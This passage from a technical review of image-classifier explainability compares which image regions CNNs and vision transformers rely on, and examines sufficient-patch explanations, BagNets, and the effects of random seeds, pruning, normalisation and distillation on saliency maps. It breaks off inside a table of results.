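DeiT-S and its distilled version share almost the same design, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of distillation. VGG19 scores 0.699 on the ordinary version's regions and 0.789 on the distilled version's, while ResNet50's score rises from 0.758 to 0.844. With PiT-S, another transformer, distillation raises VGG19's score from 0.707 to 0.800. Part of the change is general, since networks outside the older group also score higher on the distilled DeiT-S's regions. But the gain is only about half as large for ConvNeXt-T (0.041) and Swin-T (0.047), so distillation seems to bring the regions closer to those of older convolutional networks in particular.

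In the other direction, distillation made almost no difference. DeiT-S scores 0.853 on VGG19's regions, and the distilled version scores 0.852. The ordinary transformer could already recognise images from VGG19's regions, and distillation mainly changed which regions the transformer's own maps marked.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the groups use different features, combining networks from several groups should help. They averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T (82.1% accurate), Swin-T (81.2%) and ResNet50-C2 (80.0%), and the combination reached 82.9%, 0.8 percentage points above ConvNeXt-T alone. The three networks therefore don't make all the same errors, but different regions may not be the reason, because averaging can also help when the networks are copies of one design trained from different seeds. Averaging three such copies of ConvNeXt-T would have been a useful comparison.

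### Exchanging pixels between VGG networks and ResNet50

Nyiri and Gibaru ran a similar test in January 2025 on their 2,000 synthetic images. Their explanation method, R-LRP, starts from the score of a network's answer and passes it back layer by layer, giving each input a share that depends on its value and its weight. They ranked the pixels by the size of these shares, ignoring the sign, kept between 1% and 99% of them, and turned the rest black. They then measured how accurately another network classified the resulting images.

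VGG16 and VGG19 generally did well on each other's pixels. But with 99% of the pixels that mattered most to ResNet50, the VGG networks reached only 82% accuracy, below the 90% that Nyiri and Gibaru assume for complete images. They conclude that VGG networks and ResNet50 use different pixels.

This conclusion rests on only 1% of the image, or about 500 pixels at 224 by 224. Turning them black adds dark specks that could disturb a VGG network wherever they fall. Blackening a random 1% would have shown whether the choice of pixels mattered. Nyiri and Gibaru knew that the shape of a mask can affect a network's answer, so they showed the relevant pixels instead of hiding them. The problem remains, because this still means blackening all the other pixels.

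It is also unclear what "accuracy" means. The correct category for each image was the one with the highest output from "the network we use", which could be the network that supplied the pixels or the one that classified them. If it was the one that supplied them, 82% is implausibly high, since VGG16 and ResNet50 agreed on only 58.9% of the complete images.

The result also seems to conflict with the findings of Jiang and colleagues, who place VGG19 and ResNet50 in the same group. In their test, VGG19 scored 0.863 on ResNet50's regions and ResNet50 scored 0.880 on VGG19's, about as high as the scores for two copies of a ResNet50. The conflict could arise because Jiang and colleagues used blurred fill and coarse cells, while R-LRP selects individual pixels and leaves hard black edges around them.

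Nyiri and Gibaru add that ResNet50 seems to use whole areas, while the VGG networks rely on protruding or curved shapes. They base this on inspecting the selected pixels. R-LRP needs a special rule for ResNet50's skip connections, which carry information past a group of layers, so the method may contribute to the visible difference between the networks' selected pixels.

### Small crops chosen by a transformer

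A crop avoids the problem of fill because it contains only original pixels. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether ResNet-50 could classify an image from one small square chosen by DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. A transformer's attention weights control how much information each patch contributes to a summary of the image. The researchers centred a crop of 48 by 48 pixels, or 2.1% of the image, on the patch with the highest weight.

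The experiment compared DINO's crops with four alternatives on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class. ResNet-50 was most accurate on DINO's crops, followed by those of UNISAL, a neural network that predicts where people look. Crops from the centre of the image ranked third, and those chosen by GBVS, an older gaze model based on simple features such as colour and contrast, ranked fourth. ResNet-50 was least accurate on random crops.

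The centre crop is an important control because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. DINO's crops must therefore contain something more useful to ResNet-50 than a typical central patch. Dallain and colleagues conclude that DINO's attention maps work well across different model designs.

The experiment doesn't include crops chosen by ResNet-50's own saliency map, so it can't show how close DINO's crops come to the region ResNet-50 relies on. A bird's head probably helps almost any classifier, including one that normally uses the whole bird and its surroundings. DINO's attention map also isn't tied to a class, so it marks what contributes to a general summary of the image rather than the evidence for a particular answer.

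### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches directly for sufficient regions. It adjusts a mask to keep as little of an image as possible while leaving a chosen output of the network nearly unchanged. It fills the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distorted copy makes it harder for the network to rely on faint colours and textures that survive blurring. Such traces could also help a network in a blurred cross-test, and rescaling by the network's confidence on fully blurred images corrects for them only on average.

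For a transformer and a ConvNeXt, SEAMS often found different sufficient regions that preserved the outputs about equally well. Trędowicz and colleagues report that the masks were stable when the search started from different random values, so chance in the search is unlikely to explain the difference. They conclude that sufficient evidence depends on a network's design. But a smallest sufficient region isn't necessarily the only sufficient one, and the ConvNeXt might recognise the image just as well from the transformer's region.

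## Do the two networks combine the parts of an image in the same way?

A saliency map ranks the parts of an image by importance but doesn't show how a network combines them. Suppose a map of a flamingo marks the beak, the neck and the legs. The network might need all three, or it might recognise the bird from any one of them, and the map could look the same in both cases. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) found three small regions in a photograph of a goldfinch, each of which was enough for a VGG network to classify the bird confidently. The network's saliency maps didn't show this.

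### Searching for sufficient sets of patches

Shitole and colleagues divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and hide all but a few. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch is 32 pixels wide. A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of patches $N$ that keeps at least 90% of the network's confidence in its answer, while no smaller set within $N$ does. If $f_c(I)$ is the confidence in class $c$ on the whole image, and $f_c(N)$ is the confidence when only the patches in $N$ are visible, the two conditions are

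$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\,f_c(I), \qquad f_c(N') < 0.9\,f_c(I) \;\text{ for every } N' \subsetneq N$$

A network that is 80% confident about the whole image must therefore be at least 72% confident about the visible patches.

The 49 patches form about 560 trillion possible sets, far too many to test. Beam search follows only the most promising ones. With a beam width of 5, which Jiang and colleagues used in their comparison of networks, it works like this:

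1. Rank the patches with a saliency map and start with five sets, each containing one of the five most salient patches.
2. Extend each set by one patch, trying in turn the 15 most salient patches that it lacks.
3. Run the network on the resulting images, up to 75 of them, and keep the five sets with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

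Shitole and colleagues found that VGG had an explanation of ten patches or fewer, covering at most a fifth of the image, for about 80% of the ImageNet validation images. It is less clear how often an image has several explanations with no patch in common. They report an average of 1.87 such explanations per image for their widest beam, but their breakdown shows only one for 79% of the images, which would put the average near 1.2.

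Shitole and colleagues also ran the search on a ResNet. When two explanations could share one patch, the search with the widest beam found an average of 4.5 explanations per image for VGG and 3.4 for the ResNet. They suspect this difference comes from the saliency maps that guide the search. If the map is poor for one network, the search may miss some of that network's explanations, so the counts partly depend on the quality of the maps.

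Seeing several explanations seems to help people. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students to predict which of two partly hidden pictures would receive the higher confidence from the classifier. Students who saw a diagram of several explanations, with the effect of removing patches from each, averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.3 or 5.4, depending on the method, for those who saw a single saliency map. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the single maps were not significantly better than no explanation.

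### Removing one patch at a time

Jiang and colleagues use these explanations to measure how quickly a network loses confidence. They remove one patch from an explanation and run the network again. If the confidence is still at least half of what it was on the whole image, the remaining patches count as a sub-explanation, and they remove another patch from those. Otherwise, they stop removing patches from that set.

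Suppose two networks, C and D, both have the beak, neck and legs of the flamingo as an explanation. The table gives each network's confidence as a share of its confidence on the whole image.

| Visible patches | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, neck, legs | 95% | 95% |
| Beak, neck | 30% | 80% |
| Beak, legs | 25% | 75% |
| Neck, legs | 20% | 65% |
| Beak | Not tested | 55% |
| Neck | Not tested | 45% |
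| Legs | Not tested | 40% |

C needs all three patches and has no sub-explanations. D's confidence falls gradually, and it has four sub-explanations: the three pairs of patches and the beak alone. With a stricter threshold of 70%, D has only two.

One of VGG's errors shows its confidence falling gradually as parts of a real image are removed. The network classified a picture of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. Shitole and colleagues found that the fence and its reflection together gave this class a confidence of more than 83%. The fence alone still gave 52%, so the fence would count as a sub-explanation.

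Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence builds from many patches together, so that removing a few lowers it only somewhat. They call a network disjunctive if any one of several small sets of patches is enough to make it confident. Either kind can cope with a partly hidden object. If a bush hides the flamingo's legs, a compositional network becomes a little less confident, while a disjunctive one can rely on the head. A network can have both properties.

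### Counts for convolutional networks and transformers

Jiang and colleagues counted explanations and sub-explanations for 13 networks on the 5,000 ImageNet images from their cross-tests, using a blurred image as the baseline. The table gives averages per image for seven of the networks.

| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations at 80% | Sub-explanations at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
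| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |

At the 50% level, ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50, and Swin-T has 24 times as many. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers are compositional, while other convolutional networks and distilled transformers are more disjunctive.

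The label "disjunctive" doesn't fit every network in its group. ResNet50 and VGG19 have the fewest explanations of all 13 networks, so they have few alternatives. The label fits ResNet50-C2 better, because it has more explanations with fewer patches in each. ConvNeXt-T is both compositional and disjunctive by these measures. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers also depends on the threshold. DeiT-S has four times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50-C2 at 50%, but fewer at 80%.

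The averages for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T can't describe a typical image. A set of six patches contains 62 smaller sets, so ten explanations of that size could have at most 620 sub-explanations. An average of 5,360 must come mainly from images with much larger explanations, since a set of 12 patches contains 4,094 smaller sets. Counting the same set again each time a different order of removal led to it would also inflate the total. The median, or the share of the smaller sets that keep half of the confidence, would be easier to compare.

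### Receptive field and normalisation

To find out why ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues changed the networks' designs one element at a time and retrained them. They first reduced the receptive field, using 3 by 3 filters throughout ConvNeXt-T and smaller attention windows in the first two stages of Swin-T. They then replaced the normalisation layers.

A normalisation layer shifts and scales the numbers inside a network so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Batch normalisation does this separately for each feature map, using many training images. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, does it across all the feature maps of one image. Group normalisation also uses one image, but treats each group of feature maps separately.

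| Version | ConvNeXt-T: sub-explanations | Accuracy | Swin-T: sub-explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 82.1% | 7,268 | 81.2% |
| Smaller receptive field, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 81.3% | 4,276 | 81.1% |
| Smaller receptive field, batch normalisation | 673 | 80.8% | 943 | 80.6% |
| Smaller receptive field, group normalisation | 7,477 | 82.0% | 7,039 | 81.1% |

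The smaller receptive field cut the number of sub-explanations by just over 40% in both designs. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut it by a further 78%, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues had not expected normalisation to matter so much.

They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few feature maps dominate the decision, because it never scales the maps relative to one another. Hiding the patch that activates a dominant map would then greatly reduce the network's confidence. In the last block of both designs, the strongest feature maps stood out far more with batch normalisation than with the other two kinds. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to limit the strongest maps in the batch-normalised versions and see whether the number of sub-explanations rises.

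Jiang and colleagues also write that batch normalisation makes a network more disjunctive, with more explanations and fewer patches in each. Their ConvNeXt results don't show this when batch normalisation is compared with layer normalisation. Both versions have 9.31 explanations per image, with 6.50 patches in each for batch normalisation and 6.56 for layer normalisation. The group-normalised version has 6.60 explanations per image, with 7.96 patches in each. Compared with layer normalisation, batch normalisation therefore made the confidence fall faster without changing how many sets of patches were sufficient.

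Group normalisation more than doubled ConvNeXt-T's count, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the receptive field. It computes the mean and variance over the whole image, so hiding one patch can change values everywhere. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that information can travel this way. They trained small convolutional networks to output the position of each number in a sequence of 600 random numbers, although each output could depend directly on only the 64 numbers on either side. The networks located every position when they normalised over the whole sequence, but only positions near the ends without normalisation. The study did not test image classifiers, but its result suggests that the small filters of the group-normalised ConvNeXt-T may not limit it to local information.

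### Random seeds and distillation

Across the three seeds that Jiang and colleagues used, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations (standard deviation 488), and a ResNet50 with modern training averaged 214 (standard deviation 68). The difference between those two designs is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. DeiT-S varied more, averaging 3,731 with a standard deviation of 1,257, about a third of its average.

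They did not repeat ConvNeXt-T or any of the normalisation variants. If these vary as much as DeiT-S, a 40% drop in one design could easily be chance, though similar drops in both designs make this less likely. The 78% drop is less likely to be chance for the same reason, and because it is larger.

Distillation has an equally large effect without any change of normalisation. The number of sub-explanations falls from 2,408 in DeiT-S to 468 in its distilled version (81%), and from 3,862 to 334 for PiT-S (91%). The distilled versions also have more explanations with fewer patches in each. We therefore can't infer from layer normalisation alone that a network is compositional. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect of normalisation as a preference that develops during training, and a different training signal can evidently override it.

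They attribute the effect of distillation to the convolutional teacher, whose behaviour the transformers learned to imitate. Distilling the same transformers from a transformer teacher would show whether the effect depends on the type of teacher or occurs with any distillation.

### Filling the hidden patches with grey

Some sub-explanations may depend on traces of the image that survive blurring. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on four networks with a uniform grey baseline image.

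| Network | Sub-explanations at 50%, blurred | Grey | Patches per explanation, blurred | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 297 | 234 | 7.28 | 7.65 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 | 6.14 | 6.98 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 | 8.01 | 6.99 |
| LeViT-256 | 254 | 235 | 5.50 | 6.33 |

With grey patches instead of blurred ones, ConvNeXt-T still has more sub-explanations than ResNet50, but the ratio falls from about 18 to about 3. For Swin-T, it falls from about 24 to about 6. Most of the original difference therefore depended on the blur. Jiang and colleagues think grey patches disrupt the networks by adding edges, but the results would also fit if ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T were better at using blurred patches.

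The networks rank in the same order with blurred and grey patches. Swin-T has the most sub-explanations, followed by ConvNeXt-T, while ResNet50 and the distilled LeViT-256 have far fewer, in almost equal numbers. Swin-T's explanations are larger than ResNet50's only with blurred patches; with grey ones, Swin-T needs fewer patches than ResNet50.

The test with grey patches left out the normalisation variants, which is a serious gap. With the blurred baseline, ConvNeXt-T with small filters has 4.6 times as many sub-explanations under layer normalisation as under batch normalisation. Switching from the blurred baseline to grey patches reduced the ratio between ConvNeXt-T and ResNet50 by a larger factor than this, so the effect of normalisation could be much smaller or absent with grey patches.

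### BagNets and the adding up of local evidence

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) investigated whether networks simply add up evidence from separate parts of an image. They compared other networks with BagNet, which can only combine evidence in this way. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so each cell of the last feature maps depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. It gives every patch a score for each class and averages these scores over the image, ignoring where the patches are. Five separate wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal picture of one.

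The correct class was among BagNet's top five answers for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images with patches of 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet. Unexpectedly, BagNet often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the photograph.

In a BagNet, the effect of hiding several separate parts is the sum of the effects of hiding each one. If $\ell(x)$ is the class score before softmax and $\delta_i$ is the change that hides part $i$, then

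$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

as long as the parts are far enough apart. For example, if hiding the beak lowers the flamingo score by 2 and hiding the legs lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by 3. A network that accepts either part would lose little when one is hidden and much more when both are. A network that needs both parts would lose almost as much from hiding one as from hiding both.

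Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this rule. They replaced evenly spaced squares, together covering about a quarter of each image, with the average colour, first one at a time and then all together. They then correlated the sum of the separate effects with the effect of hiding all the squares at once. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet when the squares were more than 30 pixels across, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between parts. The correlation does not fully test the rule, because it would be perfect even if hiding all the squares always had exactly twice the summed effect.

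In a second test that supports the same conclusion, Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that BagNet's map ranked highest, about 13% of the image. With the map from the 17-pixel BagNet, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. Deeper networks apparently depend less on the small patches that a BagNet uses, or tolerate hidden squares better.

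VGG-16 comes close to adding up its evidence, while VGG19, a very similar network, has few sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues compare compositional behaviour to a sum, so VGG19 might be expected to have many. But the two tests leave different amounts of the image visible, and Brendel and Bethge use scores while Jiang and colleagues use probabilities.

A network that adds up scores can still lose probability abruptly. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes, and each has an explanation made up of three patches. In both networks, every patch adds a fixed amount to the correct class's lead over the other class.

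| Visible patches | Lead, network E | Probability, E | Lead, network F | Probability, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | 99% | 3 | 95% |
| Two | −1 | 27% | 1.5 | 82% |
| One | −7 | 0.1% | 0 | 50% |

If the probabilities for three patches equal those for the whole image, E has no sub-explanations and F has six, although both networks add up their evidence. Dividing by the confidence on the whole image, as Jiang and colleagues do, doesn't fix this problem. Batch normalisation and distillation might lower the counts partly by changing the scale of a network's scores. Calibrating the networks first, as Golan and colleagues did for their controversial stimuli, would help show how much of the difference remains.

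### Pixels, image parts and concepts

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the 90% threshold. If a network gives its answer a probability of 20% on the whole image, a set of patches needs to reach only 18%, and another class may then have a higher probability. They instead look for a small set of pixels that gives the network's original answer when all other pixels are set to zero. Their method hides large blocks of the image, divides the useful blocks into smaller ones, and ranks the pixels by how often they help preserve the answer. It then reveals pixels in that order until the answer returns.

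They compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average set covered 5% to 8% of the image for three ConvNeXt-V2 networks, 13% to 14% for three versions of ResNet152, and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks. With both baselines, Jiang and colleagues also found smaller explanations for ConvNeXt-T than for ResNet50, so this difference doesn't depend on the 90% threshold or the grid. It is less clear what the difference means. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, but also that networks with large sets cope less well with such unusual images.

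Their criterion has its own weakness, because a set can meet it while restoring the answer with very low confidence. They also analyse only the highest-ranked set for each image, so their results can't show whether other sets would also restore a network's answer. They propose comparing several sets per image as future work.

The grid also makes it difficult to combine results over many images, because the patch in the third row and fourth column may show a beak in one picture and water in the next. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the beam search and the 90% threshold but replaces the grid with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring, similar pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds explanations from concepts. It reports thousands of different explanations per image, but ten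 or fewer were enough to cover all the images in most of the behaviours studied. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than those with three or more.

Comparing two networks by concepts could be more specific than comparing them by counts of patches. It might show, for instance, that one network identifies flamingos by "beak or legs" and the other by "beak and legs".

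## Do two networks that give the same answers rely on the same regions?

How often two networks give the same answers from different regions probably depends on how closely they are related. Control pairs are the most closely related, because they differ only in chance factors. A compressed copy is less closely related to its original, because it keeps only part of the trained network or learns to imitate it. Networks of different designs may have nothing in common except their accuracy.

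Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal answers, yet most of the studies below report accuracy, and few report agreement.

### Copies that differ only by chance

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained the same network designs repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate each time. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Its rate is a deliberate setting, so only the copies that differ in seed or image order are strictly control pairs.

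They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a set of 77,483 chest X-rays, of which 47.2% had a label for oedema, a build-up of fluid. For the X-rays, they further trained a DenseNet-121 that had already learned from other images.

They made the saliency maps with integrated gradients and with SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output by comparing outputs with different pixels present. To compare two copies, they trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell from a map which copy it belonged to. If $M$ is the accuracy of this classifier, the separability of the two copies is

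$$S = 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

and the consistency of a design is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs of copies. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. For two digit networks with different seeds, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, so the separability was 0.946 and the consistency was only 0.054.

| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, integrated gradients |
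|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | Not reported |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | Not reported |

Changing the seed, the order or the dropout rate made little difference. Combining several networks helped only slightly. Three DenseNets voting together had a consistency of 0.34, and a group of ten ResNets trained on digits reached 0.22.

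Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks, not the explanation methods. Part of their evidence comes from retraining a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training has a single best solution. Retraining produces almost the same model, and SHAP then produces almost the same maps. They also scored how well the maps reflected each model, for example by checking whether they could use a map to predict how the output would change when they altered the image. These scores correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). They reason that if the maps are faithful, the inconsistency can only come from training. Finally, they compared copies of the small convolutional network and found that their internal activity was similar in the final layer but very different in the convolutional layers.

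This evidence shows that the copies are different networks, but it's less clear that they rely on different regions, because the consistency measure depends little on how much the regions overlap. Suppose the maps of two copies are identical except that one copy's map always has slightly more saliency in a particular background pixel. A classifier could use that pixel to tell the maps apart every time, so the consistency would be 0 even though the regions of interest were the same. Watson and colleagues chose a classifier to detect small changes, but as a result a low consistency doesn't indicate the size of the change. They show differences in the lungs, the heart and the background of three X-rays, but they don't report how much the regions overlap.

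Measured consistency also depends on the explanation method. The same DenseNets were about half as consistent with integrated gradients as with SHAP. The support vector machine result rules out randomness in SHAP as the main cause of the inconsistency, but SHAP or integrated gradients could still exaggerate small differences between networks. The support vector machine can't test for this, because almost any method would give matching maps for two nearly identical models. The weak correlations come from only a few designs, so they don't establish that the maps are faithful either.

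A cross-test, which gives one network the regions found for another, is better suited to the question. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet50s from different seeds and found that they did fairly well on one another's regions. The random seed changes the maps, but one copy can still use much of the evidence in another's region.

### Which answers change when a network is pruned

Pruning a network sets some of its weights, usually the smallest, to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) investigated which answers this changes. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of four levels of pruning. For every test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks with the most common answer among the 30 at each pruning level.

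| Weights removed | Accuracy | Images with a different majority answer | Classes affected unusually strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |

The test set has 50,000 images. Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, a net loss of roughly 110 correct answers. However, the majority answer changed on 1,819 images.

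Some of these changes may be due to chance, because two groups of 30 unpruned networks would also have different majority answers on some images. Hooker and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their test of networks with weights rounded to 16 bits gives a rough idea of what it would show. Accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 76.65%, but the majority answer differed on 2,019 images, more than with 30% pruning. Such light rounding should rarely change an answer, so many of these differences probably come from chance or from details of the set-up.

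The class counts need the same caution. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its change in accuracy, relative to the overall change, had a p-value of 0.05 or less. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would meet that threshold by chance, so the 68 classes at 30% pruning are weak evidence. The 637 classes and 5,136 images at 90% are far more than chance is likely to produce.

The images whose answers changed were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of a sample from the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. Similar classes were hard to tell apart in 44% of them, compared with 9% of the others, and the label was wrong or inadequate in 20%, compared with 9%.

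These figures suggest two reasons for a changed answer. In a picture with a canoe and a paddle, a pruned network may give more weight to a different object than the original network did, which would move its region of interest. When two kinds of crab look alike, the region might stay on the animal while the ranking of the classes changes. Hooker and colleagues made no saliency maps, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

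### Regions after pruning and distillation

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, compared maps before and after compression. They compressed networks by pruning and by distillation, with a large network as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Their main experiments used VGG16 and Pascal VOC 2012, whose photographs can each contain several classes. They made Grad-CAM maps and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, even if their overall strengths differ, and 0 when they have no active cells in common.

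| Compressed network | Score before | Score after | Similarity to the original's maps | Similarity with map matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, student with half the channels | 91.8 | 83.8 | 0.705 | 0.859 |
| VOC, student with an eighth of the channels | 91.8 | 76.9 | 0.563 | 0.842 |
| VOC, 97% of weights pruned | 91.8 | 87.4 | 0.790 | 0.920 |
| ImageNet, 60% of weights pruned | 73.4 | 73.3 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
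| ImageNet, 90% of weights pruned | 73.4 | 70.4 | 0.925 | 0.939 |

The scores are mean average precision for VOC and accuracy for ImageNet, both in per cent and, in the "after" column, without map matching.

Park and colleagues conclude that compression distorts the maps even when the predictions stay the same. On VOC, they counted only images that each network had classified correctly, so the maps explain correct answers. But compression had lowered the networks' overall performance by 4 to 15 points. The ImageNet network with 60% of its weights removed is a better test because it kept its accuracy, and its maps hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity.

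Park and colleagues also compared each map with the outline of the object at every possible threshold, and this score did fall, from 81.6 to 76.0 out of 100. The brightest point still lay on the object in 91.2% of images, down from 91.9%. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the brightest cells, while the outline score also depends on how the dim ones rank. The network therefore seems to have kept its main region while the weaker parts of the map changed.

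The VOC experiments also mix the effects of distillation and pretraining. The teacher was pretrained on ImageNet, while the students started from random weights and had only 5,717 VOC training images. The pruned VOC network inherited the teacher's weights, and its maps stayed closer to the teacher's. Pretraining the students the same way would show how much of the difference comes from their smaller size.

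To keep the regions in place, Park and colleagues add a term to the loss. In its simplest form, for one layer, the total is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta\,\left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s\rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $M_s$ and $M_t$ are the maps of the compressed and the original network, $\lVert M\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a map's squared values, and $\beta$ sets how much the term counts. Suppose the original map has the values 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0. A compressed network with 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0 has no penalty, because dividing by the length makes the two maps identical. A network with 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0 has the same length but a different pattern, and the distance is about 1.02. The version in the table uses Grad-CAM maps and randomly leaves out some of the feature maps during training, so that the compressed network doesn't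 merely copy the surface of the maps.

Training a network to produce certain Grad-CAM maps could change the maps without changing what the network relies on, so Park and colleagues checked the smallest student with other explanation methods. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the brightest point lay on the object in 65.5% of images for the teacher, 53.4% for the ordinary student and 64.1% for the student with map matching. Two other methods also showed improvements, and the student's score on VOC rose from 76.9 to 80.9. These results make it unlikely that only the maps changed, although a point on the object may still lie outside the teacher's region.

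### Does a student inherit its teacher's regions?

The maps of a teacher and a student may be similar simply because both networks learned the same task. To control for this, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a student that learned without a teacher. They made Grad-CAM maps of the correct class for 5,000 random ImageNet test images and counted how often the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's map than to the independent student's. If distillation had no effect on the regions, the distilled student's map would be closer about half the time. When they compared the teacher with two independent students trained from different seeds, the result was about 50%.

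Experiments used ResNet50 as a teacher for ResNet18, and VGG19 as a teacher for VGG11. When the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, its maps were closer to those of the teacher in clearly more than half of cases. The same was true of a method that aligns the features near the end of the two networks. Training the student to match a layer in the middle of the teacher had a smaller effect.

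So a distilled student does take on some of its teacher's regions, even when it sees only the teacher's probabilities. The test counts how often its maps are closer to the teacher's than an independent student's are, but not how much closer, so a small shift on many images would be enough for a high percentage. The result is also consistent with the large differences that Park and colleagues measured, because a distilled student's maps can be closer than an independent student's and still be far from the teacher's.

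The regions shifted without much change in the answers. Ojha and colleagues found that distillation barely increased agreement between student and teacher on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where even students trained without the teacher agreed with it at least 75% of the time. Distillation had a larger effect on unusual pictures. When VGG19 taught a ResNet18, some distillation methods raised agreement on images reduced to edges from 12% to 30% or more.

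In the map test, the teacher and student came from the same design family. Ojha and colleagues tested transformer teachers only on other properties, where the student resembled the teacher less than when both were from the same family. Images altered to mislead a ResNet50 misled an independent ResNet18 44.2% of the time and distilled ResNet18s 48% to 52% of the time. With a vision transformer as the teacher, distillation made no clear difference. Jiang and colleagues paired convolutional teachers with transformer students and found that the students' regions moved closer to those of older convolutional networks.

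### Six designs that judge whether an image looks real

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared maps from networks with no such connection. The networks predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images. The study used 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people and excluded images, such as illustrations, that were never meant to look real.

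The study covers six convolutional networks. Five learned from labelled images: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet50 that learned without labels by matching two altered copies of the same picture. The researchers kept these networks fixed and trained only a small final part, the head, to turn their features into a rating. They trained ten heads per network, each with a different seed and a different split of the images into training and test sets.

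| Network | Correlation with human ratings | After removing image quality | Grad-CAM, ten copies | Overlap of top 5% of pixels, Grad-CAM | LIME, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
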